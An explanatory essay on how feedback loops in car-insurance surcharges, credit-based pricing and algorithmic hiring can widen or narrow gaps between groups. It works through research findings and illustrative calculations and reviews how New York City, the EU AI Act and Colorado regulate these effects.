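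These estimates assume that the insurer and its rivals would have charged the same basic prices with or without monitoring. The insurer left prices unchanged for customers who refused monitoring, partly to satisfy regulators. An insurer could instead pressure people to accept by raising the price for anyone without a device. When Jin and Vasserman simulated this, a large surcharge wasn't profitable, because too many customers would rather switch to a competitor than be monitored.

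Good drivers don't receive the full benefit of their scores. Rivals can't see the scores, so if monitoring shows that someone is 30% safer than expected, the insurer can offer a much smaller discount than 30% and still be cheaper than anyone else. Volunteers who got a discount were also less sensitive to their renewal price than unmonitored customers, while those who got a surcharge or no discount were more sensitive. This may explain why the insurer rarely imposed surcharges on volunteers.

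In Jin and Vasserman's simulation, customers end up worse off when a regulator forces the insurer to share its scores so that rivals can compete for safe drivers. The insurer can no longer earn back the discount it pays people to join, so it offers a smaller one and fewer people volunteer. The revised version reaches the same conclusion. Sharing claims records, as the five insurers in the earlier example could do, doesn't have this drawback, because insurers have to record claims anyway.

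California prohibits this kind of monitoring and other states limit it, largely to protect privacy, according to a 2023 article in the Journal of Legal Analysis summarized in InsuranceNewsNet's *Researcher from University of Chicago Provides Details of New Studies and Findings*. The article argues that the lives such tracking could save far outweigh the loss of privacy. Jin and Vasserman's results give this argument some support, since safer driving produced most of the gain in their study. But drivers were safer only while they had the device, and the participants were those who minded it least, so one can't estimate how many accidents a ban fails to prevent by taking 30% of all the accidents in a state.

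### When is a dent worth a claim?

The 30% fall is unlikely to result from a change in reporting. Jin and Vasserman concentrated on liability claims, which involve another person who usually wants to be paid. The insurer also didn't use the monitoring data when it handled claims or set surcharges, so drivers who volunteered for monitoring had no special reason to hide an accident.

Someone who backs into a post has more choice about whether to file a claim. Jin and Vasserman describe filing after a single-car accident as almost entirely discretionary. Only about 28% of the insurer's claims were liability claims, and the rest included claims for damage to the customer's own car.

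A customer who claims gets the cost of the repair minus the deductible, which is the part of a loss that the policy leaves to the customer. In return, he pays a surcharge for as long as the claim counts against him. Claiming is worthwhile if

repair cost − deductible > surcharge per period × number of periods

The average customer paid $632 every six months for all types of cover. Suppose the deductible is $500 and the surcharge lasts three years, or six periods.

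| Surcharge | Extra premium over three years | Smallest repair worth claiming for |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $379 | $879 |
| 20% | $758 | $1,258 |
| 30% | $1,138 | $1,638 |
| 50% | $1,896 | $2,396 |

With a 20% surcharge, a driver who claims for an $1,100 repair would get $600 from the insurer and then pay an extra $758, so he saves $158 by not filing the claim. The same surcharge gives him much less reason to drive carefully. If he makes 0.05 claims per period and becomes 30% safer, he avoids 0.015 claims, which saves him an average of $11 in surcharges. (He also avoids deductibles and injuries, but he would do so without a surcharge.) The device in Jin and Vasserman's study gave drivers feedback on every trip, whereas a surcharge applies only after an accident, which may never happen.

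To see what this does to an insurer's records, suppose 1,000 drivers together have 60 single-car accidents a year, with repair costs spread evenly between $500 and $3,500. Nobody changes how they drive, and they file a claim only when doing so saves them money.

| Surcharge | Accidents | Claims | Average repair claimed for | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | $2,000 | $90,000 |
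| 10% | 60 | 52 | $2,190 | $88,600 |
| 50% | 60 | 22 | $2,948 | $54,100 |

With a 50% surcharge, the insurer gets 63% fewer claims and could easily mistake unreported accidents for better driving. The mistake may not matter for setting next year's prices, because customers who pay for their own dents do cost the insurer less, and small claims are expensive to process. But if the insurer changes the surcharge by promising to forgive every customer's first accident, many of the missing claims will return. A model trained on the old records would then predict costs of $54,100 when the true figure could be as high as $90,000.

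The size of claims helps to tell withheld claims from safer driving. In the table, every row has 22 claims for repairs above $2,396, because those are worth claiming for even with the highest surcharge. Only the number of smaller claims falls, whereas safer driving should reduce the number of large claims too. An insurer could also check whether liability claims and accidents reported to the police fell by as much as claims for dents.

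A monitoring device might record a minor collision that the customer never reported. But if an insurer used the device to find unreported collisions, customers would have another reason to refuse it, and those with collisions to hide would probably refuse first.

Jin and Vasserman's records include surcharges and claims, but not accidents that people didn't report. The incentive to withhold small claims at this insurer is therefore well documented, but the number withheld is unknown.

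### How much does one claim reveal?

Insurers can justify a surcharge after a claim because people who have claimed are riskier on average. Suppose half the drivers in a group make 3 claims per 100 drivers per period and the other half make 7. Seven of every ten claims then come from the riskier half, so a driver who has just claimed has an expected rate of 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8 per 100, compared with 5 for the whole group. That difference would justify a surcharge of 16%.

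The right surcharge for a claim depends on how much drivers differ in ways the insurer hasn't priced. Jin and Vasserman estimate this hidden spread at 0.43, on a logarithmic scale, for drivers who aren't new. If claims are rare and risk follows the bell curve they assume on that scale, one claim multiplies a driver's expected claim rate by about e^(0.43²), or 1.20. An earlier study they cite found a spread of only 0.15, which gives a multiplier of 1.02. These estimates justify a surcharge of about 2% to 20% for a single claim. The surcharges of up to 50% may have gone to customers with several claims or traffic violations, or they may be larger than the evidence warrants. The Israeli truck insurer in Rubinstein's study gave claims too much weight when it refused customers because of recent claims that did little to predict their future costs.

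Withheld claims complicate this calculation. If people pay for small repairs themselves whenever they can, those who still claim will tend to be people who didn't understand the surcharge or couldn't afford the repair. A claim for a $900 repair may then be better evidence of a customer's savings than of their driving.

### Missouri's rule on accidents that weren't the driver's fault

An insurer might want to charge a driver more even after an accident that someone else caused. A driver who has been hit from behind twice may often drive in heavy traffic and could well be hit again. Romero (2026) reports in *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul* that Missouri is seeking to ban such surcharges and to require actuarial justification for all car insurance rates by 2028.

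Regulations published by the Missouri Secretary of State, which date from the late 1970s, forbid insurers to raise a premium because of an accident that was not the customer's fault. Examples include damage to a lawfully parked car, a collision with an animal, and damage by a hit-and-run driver if the customer reports it to the authorities within 24 hours. According to the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Summaries of Proposed Rules*, a proposed amendment would limit this rule to policies issued or renewed before January 1, 2028. A proposed new rule would set standards for car insurance rates and define when they are unfairly discriminatory. The public can comment before either change takes effect.

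A ban like this may deprive insurers of a useful predictor, but it also removes a reason to hide accidents. The hit-and-run provision even rewards customers for creating a record. But for accidents the customer did cause, the existing rule lets the insurer ask for a higher premium because it paid a claim, so someone who pays for his own dent doesn't give the insurer that justification.

Another Missouri rule makes hiding an accident slightly less attractive. Insurers there can't use a customer's accidents or violations to set the price of cover for fire, theft or being hit by an uninsured driver. If that cover made up $132 of the $632 premium, a 20% surcharge would apply only to the other $500. The surcharge would total $600 over three years, and the smallest repair worth claiming for would fall from $1,258 to $1,100.

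### The same accidents, with and without savings

Drivers can avoid a surcharge by paying for a repair themselves only if they have the money. Suppose 1,000 drivers have savings and another 1,000 don't. Both groups drive equally well and have the same 60 accidents as before, and the surcharge is 20%. The drivers with savings claim only for repairs above $1,258. Those without savings claim for every repair above the $500 deductible, because they need the car for work and can't pay for the repair themselves.

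| | Accidents | Claims | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 60 | 45 | $84,200 |
| Without savings | 60 | 60 | $90,000 |

People without savings make 34% more claims than people with savings, although they cost the insurer only 7% more and have no more accidents. Jin and Vasserman note that many insurers' models predict only how often claims occur, because the size of a claim varies so much. An insurer using such a model would charge people without savings about a third more for this type of cover. They would then pay a higher price for belonging to a group that claims more, as well as a surcharge for making claims.

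Insurers don't usually know how much a customer has in the bank, but in much of the US they can use credit records. A credit-based insurance score is calculated from such a record to predict insurance claims rather than loan repayments. The insurer Jin and Vasserman studied used records that included late payments and bankruptcies.

Insurers link good credit to careful habits, and regulators can check each rating factor against past claims, which keeps insurers from inventing factors. But in the example, a factor for having no savings would easily pass that check, even though the two groups drive equally well. Credit records could predict claims without predicting accidents in the same way, as critics believe they do.

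Injuries to other people would be a better test, because they are harder to leave unreported than a dent. If people with poor credit also caused more injuries per mile, filing habits couldn't be the whole explanation. The insurers could be right that credit predicts risk under liability cover, even if the critics are right that it reflects filing habits for small repairs. A single credit factor for the whole policy would then be wrong for both.

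### From a surcharge to a lapse in cover

Higher prices could also damage the very records that insurers use to set prices. Suppose a driver who pays $380 has an accident and gets a 20% surcharge, which brings his premium to $456. He can't keep up the payments and has no insurance for two months, during which he also falls behind on a credit card. When he applies again, the insurer charges 10% more for the lapse and 15% more for his credit record. His premium is now 456 × 1.10 × 1.15, or about $577. It has gone up by 52% after a single accident. (The last two percentages are invented.)

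The evidence for this chain is uneven:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A claim raises the premium | Measured at Jin and Vasserman's insurer, at 10% to 50% |
| A higher premium makes customers leave | Measured there too, using the insurer's own price changes |
| Some of those who leave go without insurance | Inferred |
| The higher premium damages their credit record | Inferred |
| Credit and insurance history affect the next premium | Documented as factors in the insurer's pricing, without a separate figure for the effect of a lapse |

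The gap is in the middle because an insurer's records end when a customer leaves. Jin and Vasserman's model doesn't include the option of driving uninsured, so it treats everyone who left as having bought a policy elsewhere. This is probably right for many of them. The model implies that the average customer gave up $284 a year by not moving to a cheaper insurer, so a driver who gets a $76 surcharge may be able to save more than that by switching. A driver who has just made a claim has fewer cheaper options, because competitors can see the claim.

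Buying less cover is another way to save money, but 36% of the insurer's customers already had the legal minimum liability cover. If their premium rises and they can't find a better price, they have to pay it, drop any optional cover, stop driving or break the law.

Premiums may affect credit records less than the example suggests. Customers generally pay insurers in advance, so someone who stops paying owes little, and the missed payment may never reach a credit file. A premium is more likely to damage a credit record indirectly, when a driver pays it and then can't pay another bill. Losing a job could also lead someone to cancel their insurance and miss card payments in the same month, and a researcher who saw only those two records might wrongly blame the premium for the missed payments.

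Even if every link exists, the loop does not have to grow. Suppose a 10% price rise causes an extra 3% of drivers to let their cover lapse, and each of them pays 10% more afterwards. Among 1,000 drivers, 30 would lapse. Their higher premiums would raise the group's average by 0.3%, which would cause about one more lapse, and then the process would nearly stop. In terms of the earlier theory, people's response is too weak to keep changing the data. The effect on those 30 drivers would still be serious, but an insurer that watched only its average premium would hardly notice it.

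The effect could spread to others if people without insurance keep driving. When one of them causes an accident, the victim may have to claim under their own uninsured-driver coverage. The insurer then records the cost against a customer who wasn't at fault. In Missouri it can't recover the money by raising the price for drivers with bad records, so it might charge more in areas where such accidents are common. Higher prices there could lead more people to drive uninsured. This loop is also inferred, and its strength would depend on how many people stop buying insurance when prices rise.

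Monitoring could lower the premium of a careful driver with a poor credit record, because it gives the insurer evidence of how he drives. At the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied, the discount for a good score lasted beyond the first renewal, long after the device was gone. But only new customers could join the programme, and their cars had to be built in 1995 or later. Jin and Vasserman also estimate that people with newer cars and better insurance and traffic records minded being monitored less. The drivers with the most to gain from replacing a bad record with a good score may therefore have been among the least likely to volunteer.

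## Do the loops widen or narrow gaps between groups?

If the drivers with the worst records are also the least likely to accept monitoring, the gap between their premiums and other people's will probably grow. Feedback can amplify bias, but it can also correct errors, as it did for the hiring model that overrated group B. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) calls a loop reinforcing if it keeps pushing a population in the same direction, and balancing if it resists change. The same decision can start either kind of loop, depending on who applies next and on how acceptance or rejection affects people.

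### Accepting 40% of one group and 50% of another

Suppose group B makes up 40% of an employer's applicants, and the employer accepts 40% of them and 50% of group A. Everyone in the next round hears about the job from someone the employer accepted, and belongs to the same group as that person. B's share of the next round's applicants is then

(0.40 × 0.40) / (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about 35%

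Suppose instead that only half of each round's applicants come through people already accepted. The other half are new, and 40% of them belong to group B.

| Round | B's share if all applicants come through people accepted | B's share if half are new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 35% | 37% |
| 3 | 30% | 36% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 10 | 8% | 35% |

In the middle column, each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by 0.8, so B's share falls towards zero even though the acceptance rates never change. This employer would pass the four-fifths rule in every round, because its impact ratio is exactly 0.80. In the last column, new applicants counteract this decline, and B's share settles near 35%. If only a tenth of applicants were new, it would settle near 16%.

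If the employer accepts both groups at the same rate from round 4 onwards, B's share in the middle column stays at 25%, because past decisions still determine who hears about the job. In the last column, it climbs back to 40%.

To raise B's share without new applicants, the employer would have to accept B at a higher rate than A. Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, study employers or universities that do this on purpose. Each one chooses the mix of applicants that maximizes

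average score of those selected − λ × (minority share of those selected − target share)²

where λ sets how much the target matters. With a target of 40% and a pool that is 25% B, an employer might select 28% from B. The next pool then contains slightly more people from B, and the employer can move closer to its target. If both groups have the same spread of scores, Puranik and colleagues prove that the pool and the selections both converge to the target.

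This result depends on the model's assumptions, however. When Puranik and colleagues assumed that only some of the people selected become role models for later applicants, employers acting separately could make the minority's share fall round after round. The share grew again when the employers chose a policy jointly. All applicants in the model also rank the employers in the same order, which avoids the question of which applicants go to which employer.

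Gaps can open even between groups that start out equal. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models access to college, with social networks giving a small advantage to whichever group has more successful members. It finds that this advantage is enough to separate the groups permanently, so reaching equal shares once would not guarantee that they stay equal.

### A fairness rule that can lower a group's scores

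Early research on fair algorithms mostly judged a model on one fixed set of records. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examined how fairness rules affect people after the decision, using the example of a bank that lends by credit score. Repaying a loan earns the bank money and raises the borrower's score, while defaulting does the opposite. A default usually costs the bank far more than a repaid loan earns it. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score.

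Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, so it breaks even on someone with an 80% chance of repaying. Repaying adds 50 points to a score and defaulting subtracts 100, so a loan raises someone's expected score if their chance of repaying is above 67%. Of every 100 people in the disadvantaged group B, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

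| Share of group B that gets a loan | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +7.0 points |
| 50% | +10.8 points |
| 80% | +3.3 points |
| 100% | −1.8 points |

A rule that makes the bank lend to people with a 75% chance of repaying helps them, although the bank loses an average of $250 on each loan. Further loans go to people who are as likely to default as to repay, and their scores fall by an average of 25 points. At 80%, group B gains less than it would with no rule.

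Demographic parity, which here means lending to both groups at the same rate, can push a bank to make too many loans to one group. If group A is much larger than group B and the bank wants to lend to 80% of A, the cheapest way to comply is to lend to nearly 80% of B as well. The risk of too many loans is therefore greatest for small groups. Equal opportunity, an alternative, requires equal lending rates only among people who would repay. Liu and colleagues found settings where demographic parity harms the disadvantaged group and equal opportunity helps it, and others where the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can even lead a bank to lend less to that group than it would without the rule.

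Both rules look better if the bank underestimates B's ability to repay. Without a rule, the bank then lends too little, so more good borrowers could get loans under either rule.

They also look better if rejection harms applicants. Liu and colleagues assume that a refused loan doesn't change the applicant's score but, as She and colleagues point out, someone who is turned down may apply to several other lenders, and each credit check can lower the score. If every rejection lowered the applicant's score by 10 points, the bank's own choice in the example would lower B's average score by 1 point, and lending to 80% would raise it by about 1 point. Rejection may also harm job seekers, since it can lengthen the gap on a resume.

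In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use nearly the same model to ask whether a fairer policy that looks expensive on old records could end up costing the bank nothing. Suppose an applicant has exactly an 80% chance of repaying, so the bank breaks even on a first loan. If repaying raises that chance to 85%, a second loan earns the bank $250 on average. Four out of five such borrowers will repay the first loan, so lending to each of them is worth about $200 in the next round. Applicants the bank rejects stay at 80%, so it would still only break even by lending to them in the next round.

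Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, a bank that gives fairness little or no weight could choose a fairer policy that, once people have responded, does at least as well for both the bank and the worst-off group, and better for one of them. This result applies to Rawlsian fairness, which aims to reduce the burden on the worst-off group. A rule that equalizes the groups may also make the bank accept fewer people from the advantaged group, so its gain on the disadvantaged group has to exceed that loss. In tests on US credit scores of Black and white consumers, fairer policies again did at least as well for both sides, and better for one, than policies with a small weight on fairness, though the researchers had to assume how much each loan changed a score.

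A bank that measures success by the accuracy of its decisions can benefit when borrowers become worse off, because defaults can make people easier to classify. If it rejects everyone with a 50% chance of repaying, it is wrong about half of them. If defaults reduce that chance to 20%, it is wrong about only a fifth.

### Models that fit the people who remain

A model can also drive a group away by serving it badly. Suppose a job site uses one model to recommend vacancies to everybody. The model mostly fits the larger group, because most of the errors it could make involve that group. People in the smaller group get poor recommendations, and some of them leave. Those who stay then count for even less when the next version is trained.

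In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which members of the smaller group keep leaving until none remain. The final model is performatively stable because no other model fits the remaining people better, so it would pass a stability test. In another case, nobody leaves, but people change their features to suit the model, and the accuracy gap between the groups grows. These cases prove that a stable model can polarize groups, but they can't show how often this happens, because Jin and colleagues chose the starting data and people's responses to produce the effect.

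One possible remedy is distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst mix of cases it might plausibly face. This gives more weight to people the model currently gets wrong. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) tested the method on synthetic data in which 80% of people belonged to group A and no simple model could fit both groups well.

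| After 30 rounds | Correct for group A | Correct for group B | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 89–90% | 54% | 83–84% |
| Robust retraining | 69–74% | 66–67% | 68–73% |

Robust retraining closed most of the gap, but more by worsening predictions for group A than by improving them for group B.

Jin and colleagues argue that such remedies can also keep retraining from settling on a stable model. In an insurance version of their example, an insurer charges everyone the same premium, and each customer costs it either $400 or $600. At a premium of $520, 60% of its customers are from the costlier group, and at $480 only 40% are. When the insurer charges $520, its error is larger for the cheaper group, so it gives that group 60% of the weight, which sets the new premium at 0.6 × $400 + 0.4 × $600 = $480. Its error is then larger for the costlier group, so it reverses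 the weights, returns to $520 and keeps alternating between the two premiums.

This example counts less against robust optimization than it seems to, because the insurer bases its weights on the old premium's errors. Strictly applied, robust optimization means choosing the premium with the smallest error under the worst allowed weights. Here that premium is $500, which is $100 away from each group's cost, and the insurer would keep charging it.

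Penalizing the difference between the groups' errors can cause trouble of another kind. The penalty can remove the curvature that the convergence theorem needs. Jin and colleagues propose three rules that preserve it:

- Penalize the square of each group's average loss.
- Penalize the square of each person's loss, which requires no data on group membership.
- Give each group more weight the larger its loss was in the previous round.

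Retraining with any of these three rules provably settles on a single model if people respond weakly enough to the model. A heavier penalty requires a weaker response. In a test on real credit records with invented responses, penalizing individual losses clearly narrowed the gap between two age groups, while the other two rules barely changed it.

### Can feedback reconcile conflicting definitions of fairness?

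Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B can do a job. An employer's test passes 90% of people who can do it and 20% of those who can't. The last column shows what would happen if more people in B learned the job.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do the job | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Pass the test | 62% | 48% | 62% |
| Can do the job, among those who pass | 87% | 75% | 87% |

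The test makes errors at the same rate in both groups, which is one definition of fairness. But before the training it passes more people from A, and someone from A who passes is more likely to be able to do the job, so it fails two other common definitions. Research from the late 2010s proved that an imperfect test generally can't satisfy even two of these three definitions when the groups differ in ability. If the groups have the same ability, a test can satisfy all three.

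An employer might be able to close the gap in ability between the groups, since people decide whether to train partly by looking at its hiring rule. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* that one score with a single cutoff isn't enough. The employer has to give group B a stronger incentive to train, which requires a separate cutoff for B. But separate cutoffs produce different error rates for the two groups.

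An employer that assesses many skills has more options. It can use learnable skills to influence training in each group, and adjust the weights on skills people can't change to keep the error rates equal. Under the paper's assumptions, many such rules satisfy all three definitions and equalize ability.

The employer must know how workers will respond, including what training costs each group, and workers must know what the employer rewards. The employer must also score the two groups by different formulas, and Liu and colleagues note that even separate cutoffs may face legal challenges. In a simulation, the method came close to satisfying all three definitions on workers whose data it had not used. Somerstep and colleagues consider only where the groups end up, so applicants who arrive before then have no assurance of equal treatment.

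### Who buys insurance when prices ignore risk?

*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes two views of how pricing affects customers. Supporters of risk-based premiums expect low-risk customers to leave if they have to pay for others, and people to take more care when they bear the cost of their own risk. Supporters of pooling expect some people to lose affordable cover if they must pay the full cost of a risk that isn't their fault.

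Both can be right about the same market. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and insuring a person costs $400 in A and $600 in B. When each group's premium equals its cost, everyone in A buys insurance. In B, two people go without for every dollar the premium exceeds $450, so 300 are uninsured. A regulator then requires a single premium, and the insurer adjusts it to cover the average cost of whoever buys.

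| Pricing | Premium | Buyers in A | Buyers in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate premiums | $400 and $600 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,700 |
| One premium, and each dollar above $400 drives away one person in A | $500 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| One premium, and each dollar above $400 drives away three people in A | $514 | 658 | 872 | 1,530 |

If A isn't very sensitive to price, the rule removes the gap in coverage and increases the total number of people insured. If A is three times as sensitive, the rule still helps B, but fewer people are insured than before, and A now has lower coverage than B.

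Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise that limits how much premiums can differ among people who match on every permitted rating factor. If the lowest premium must be at least 80% of the highest, and equal numbers of people from each group buy insurance, A pays about $444 and B about $556. The method guarantees that premiums cover expected costs for a given mix of customers, but it doesn't model how that mix changes when some customers leave.

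In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) compare pricing models on accuracy and several definitions of fairness, and search for combinations that do reasonably well on all of them. A flexible machine-learning model predicted claims better than a generalized linear model but produced larger disparities. The study leaves out competition and customer loyalty, so its results can't show who would buy at the fairer prices.

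*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) simulates who buys health insurance. Two insurers set prices for 1,000 people with high, middle or low incomes, and each person picks an insurer or goes uninsured. A regulator taxes an insurer more when its share of customers differs more between income groups.

Thibodeau and colleagues prove that such a tax can affect the whole market by acting on individual firms. If the share of people each insurer covers differs by at most ε between groups, the uninsured share differs by at most n × ε, where n is the number of insurers. With many insurers, this limit still allows a large gap. Suppose ten insurers each cover 9% of high-income people and 5% of low-income people. Each insurer has a gap of only 4 points, but 10% of high-income people and 50% of low-income people are uninsured, a gap of 40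 points.

The next table gives the results for two insurers, with the paper's fairness scores converted into the gaps they imply.

| Simulated market | Largest gap in uninsured rates between income groups | Share of people uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 17.9 points | 13.7% |
| Simple tax | 10.5 points | 12.0% |
| Tax designed by a learning algorithm | 10.5 points | 12.1% |
| Insurers collude on prices | 14.9 points | 33.5% |

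Both taxes narrowed the gap and got slightly more people insured. Collusion also narrowed the gap, but by pricing out people at every income level. In a similar simulation of consumer credit, the algorithm's tax narrowed the gap while the share of people without a loan rose from 17.3% to 21.8%. Fewer low-income people went without a loan, but more middle- and high-income people did.

Thibodeau and colleagues warn that equal access is not enough if it comes from excluding more people. Their measure of social welfare has the same weakness, because it multiplies the firms' profits by the fairness score and omits what customers gain. As a result, measured welfare is highest when the insurers collude. The size of the effects also depends on the assumed price sensitivities, which are more than three times as high for low-income people as for high-income people.

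Some real-world evidence suggests that cheaper cover changes who buys it. *Efficient Subsidy Targeting in the Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2025) reports that larger federal tax credits, in place since 2021, brought more low-income people into the US marketplaces for individual health insurance. Using enrolment data from Maryland, it estimates that extra subsidies are relatively cost-effective for low-income customers but that keeping high-income customers is prohibitively expensive. A subsidy also avoids charging low-risk customers more. In the example with groups A and B, paying $100 towards each premium in B would leave more people insured (1,900) than any row of that table, at a public cost of $90,000.

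Fairness rules can also apply to a seller's predictions of who will buy. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) shows, in a simple model of pricing in general, that there can be two ways to make those predictions equally accurate for two groups, one that leaves customers better off and one that leaves them worse off. A regulator that checks only accuracy can't tell which it will get.

### Conditions that widen or narrow a gap

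The table sorts the conditions by what happens after a decision. Most of these conditions come from proofs and simulations that vary one at a time, but a real employer or insurer may face several at once.

| After a decision | A gap tends to widen if | A gap tends to narrow if |
|---|---|---|
| New people apply | They come through people already accepted | They come from outside, whatever the firm decided before |
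| The firm collects outcomes | It underrates a group and so rarely tests its estimate | It overrates a group, or explores, and so gets results that correct it |
| Accepted people's records change | The firm accepts many people who are likely to fail | It accepts people just below its cutoff who are likely to succeed |
| Rejected people's records change | Each rejection makes the next one more likely | Rejection leaves no mark, or people can improve and apply again |
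| People react to poor predictions | The group with the larger errors leaves | It stays, and the firm gives its errors more weight |
| A rule equalizes premiums | Low-risk customers leave quickly | Low-risk customers stay, and high-risk customers can now afford cover |

Acceptance doesn't always improve people's prospects either. Puranik and colleagues describe 2020 work by Zhang, Tu and others that separates a "leg-up" effect, where acceptance helps people stay qualified, from a "lack of motivation" effect, where it makes them less likely to stay qualified. Accepting more people from a disadvantaged group would tend to raise the group's qualifications under the leg-up effect and lower them under the lack of motivation effect.

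An employer can check the first row of the table fairly easily by asking applicants how they heard about the job. If nearly all of them heard through current staff, even a small difference in acceptance rates could gradually remove one group from the applicant pool.

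## Do laws and audits catch these effects?

Audits usually test one model at one moment, but feedback develops over several rounds and can pass from one firm to another. An employer can pass New York City's required bias audit without ever asking applicants how they heard about a job. The table compares three sets of rules and the leading US lawsuit on feedback over time and feedback between firms.

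| Rule or case | What it covers | Effects over time | Effects across firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Tools for hiring and promotion | Only by repeating the audit each year | No |
| EU AI Act | Hiring, and life and health insurance | Yes, once the duties apply | Hardly |
| Colorado's insurance rules | Life, car and health insurers' use of external data | Partly, through monitoring | No |
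| *Mobley v. Workday* | One vendor's screening tools | Applications since September 2020, for the age claim | Yes, among that vendor's customers |

### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool in the city without a bias audit and notice to candidates, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department has enforced the law since July 2023. The audit must take place no more than a year before the tool is used, according to the department's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, calls the law the world's first to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It notes that the audits cover only race and gender, not age or disability.

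For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate impact ratios from the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the employer's cutoff. Suppose a model scores 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. If 318 from A and 182 from B score above the median, the rates are 53% and 45.5%, a ratio of 0.86. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and ten of them are from B, the interview rates are 6.7% and 2.5%, a ratio of 0.38. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, which can hide gaps like those at individual pymetrics positions.

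Repeating the audit every year doesn't reveal a feedback loop that changes who applies. The employer that recruited only through people it had already accepted would report a ratio of 0.80 every time, even as group B shrank from 40% of its applicants to 8%. By round 17, B's share would be below 2%, and the city's rules would then let the auditor leave B out of the calculation.

Few employers publish an audit. Wright and colleagues found audit reports from only 5% of employers, and 96% of the published audits had passing impact ratios, according to Galdón-Clavell. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's own judgement, and outsiders can't see whether a firm uses one. The firm largely decides that for itself, and one with a poor result has good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. If firms with passing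 results were ten times as likely to publish as firms with failing ones, 96% among published audits would correspond to about 71% among all of them. (The factor of ten is invented.)

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing mistakes in its compliance reviews and the way it handled complaints (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Better enforcement would produce more audits without changing the ratios they measure.

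The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires the city to study how algorithmic tools affect hiring. That study could examine feedback, but it covers only the city's own employees, and the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

### The EU's wording on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act addresses feedback more directly. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list, so the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply to the driving monitors, accident surcharges and loyalty pricing described earlier. It is also unclear whether the Act's definition of AI covers a plain generalized linear model, which can create the same feedback as a neural network.

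Article 15 applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures to address any such feedback loops. A hiring model that learns each week from the applicants it recommended fits this description well.

Other loops fit it less well:

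- A vendor might train a model once a year and release it as a new version. Whether such a system "continues to learn" is open to argument.
- In the earlier example of a premium that rose from $400 to $571, each new premium matched the previous year's claims. A life insurer could cause the same rise by driving away healthy customers, and it could argue that none of its outputs was biased.
- If a rejection lengthens someone's employment gap and another employer's software then marks them down for it, the output of one system has become the input of another. Neither developer can see the whole loop.

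Article 10 partly closes the first of these gaps. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. This requirement applies whether or not the system keeps learning after its sale.

Article 72 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep collecting and analysing data on its performance after sale, throughout its lifetime. At Barcelona's employment agency, Galdón-Clavell found that the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Audits a few years apart could therefore have produced very different results, which suggests why continued monitoring matters. But a provider depends on its customers for much of the performance data, and the Barcelona agency didn't systematically collect employers' final decisions.

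Nobody yet knows how regulators will apply these articles to hiring or insurance. An amendment agreed in May 2026 delayed the high-risk duties for these uses until December 2, 2027.

### Colorado's rules on outside data

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using external consumer data, such as credit scores and shopping habits, or models that rely on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. The state's regulation on how insurers must govern these models has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025. It requires insurers to keep an inventory of the data and models, document their tests for discrimination, and monitor models for drift, a growing mismatch between a model and current data.

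Drift monitoring would detect the effects of feedback but not identify the cause. In the example of the rising premium, average claims rose from $520 to $556 in a year, and a monitor would show that the model was now underestimating claims. The usual remedy is to retrain the model, which led the insurer to raise the premium again.

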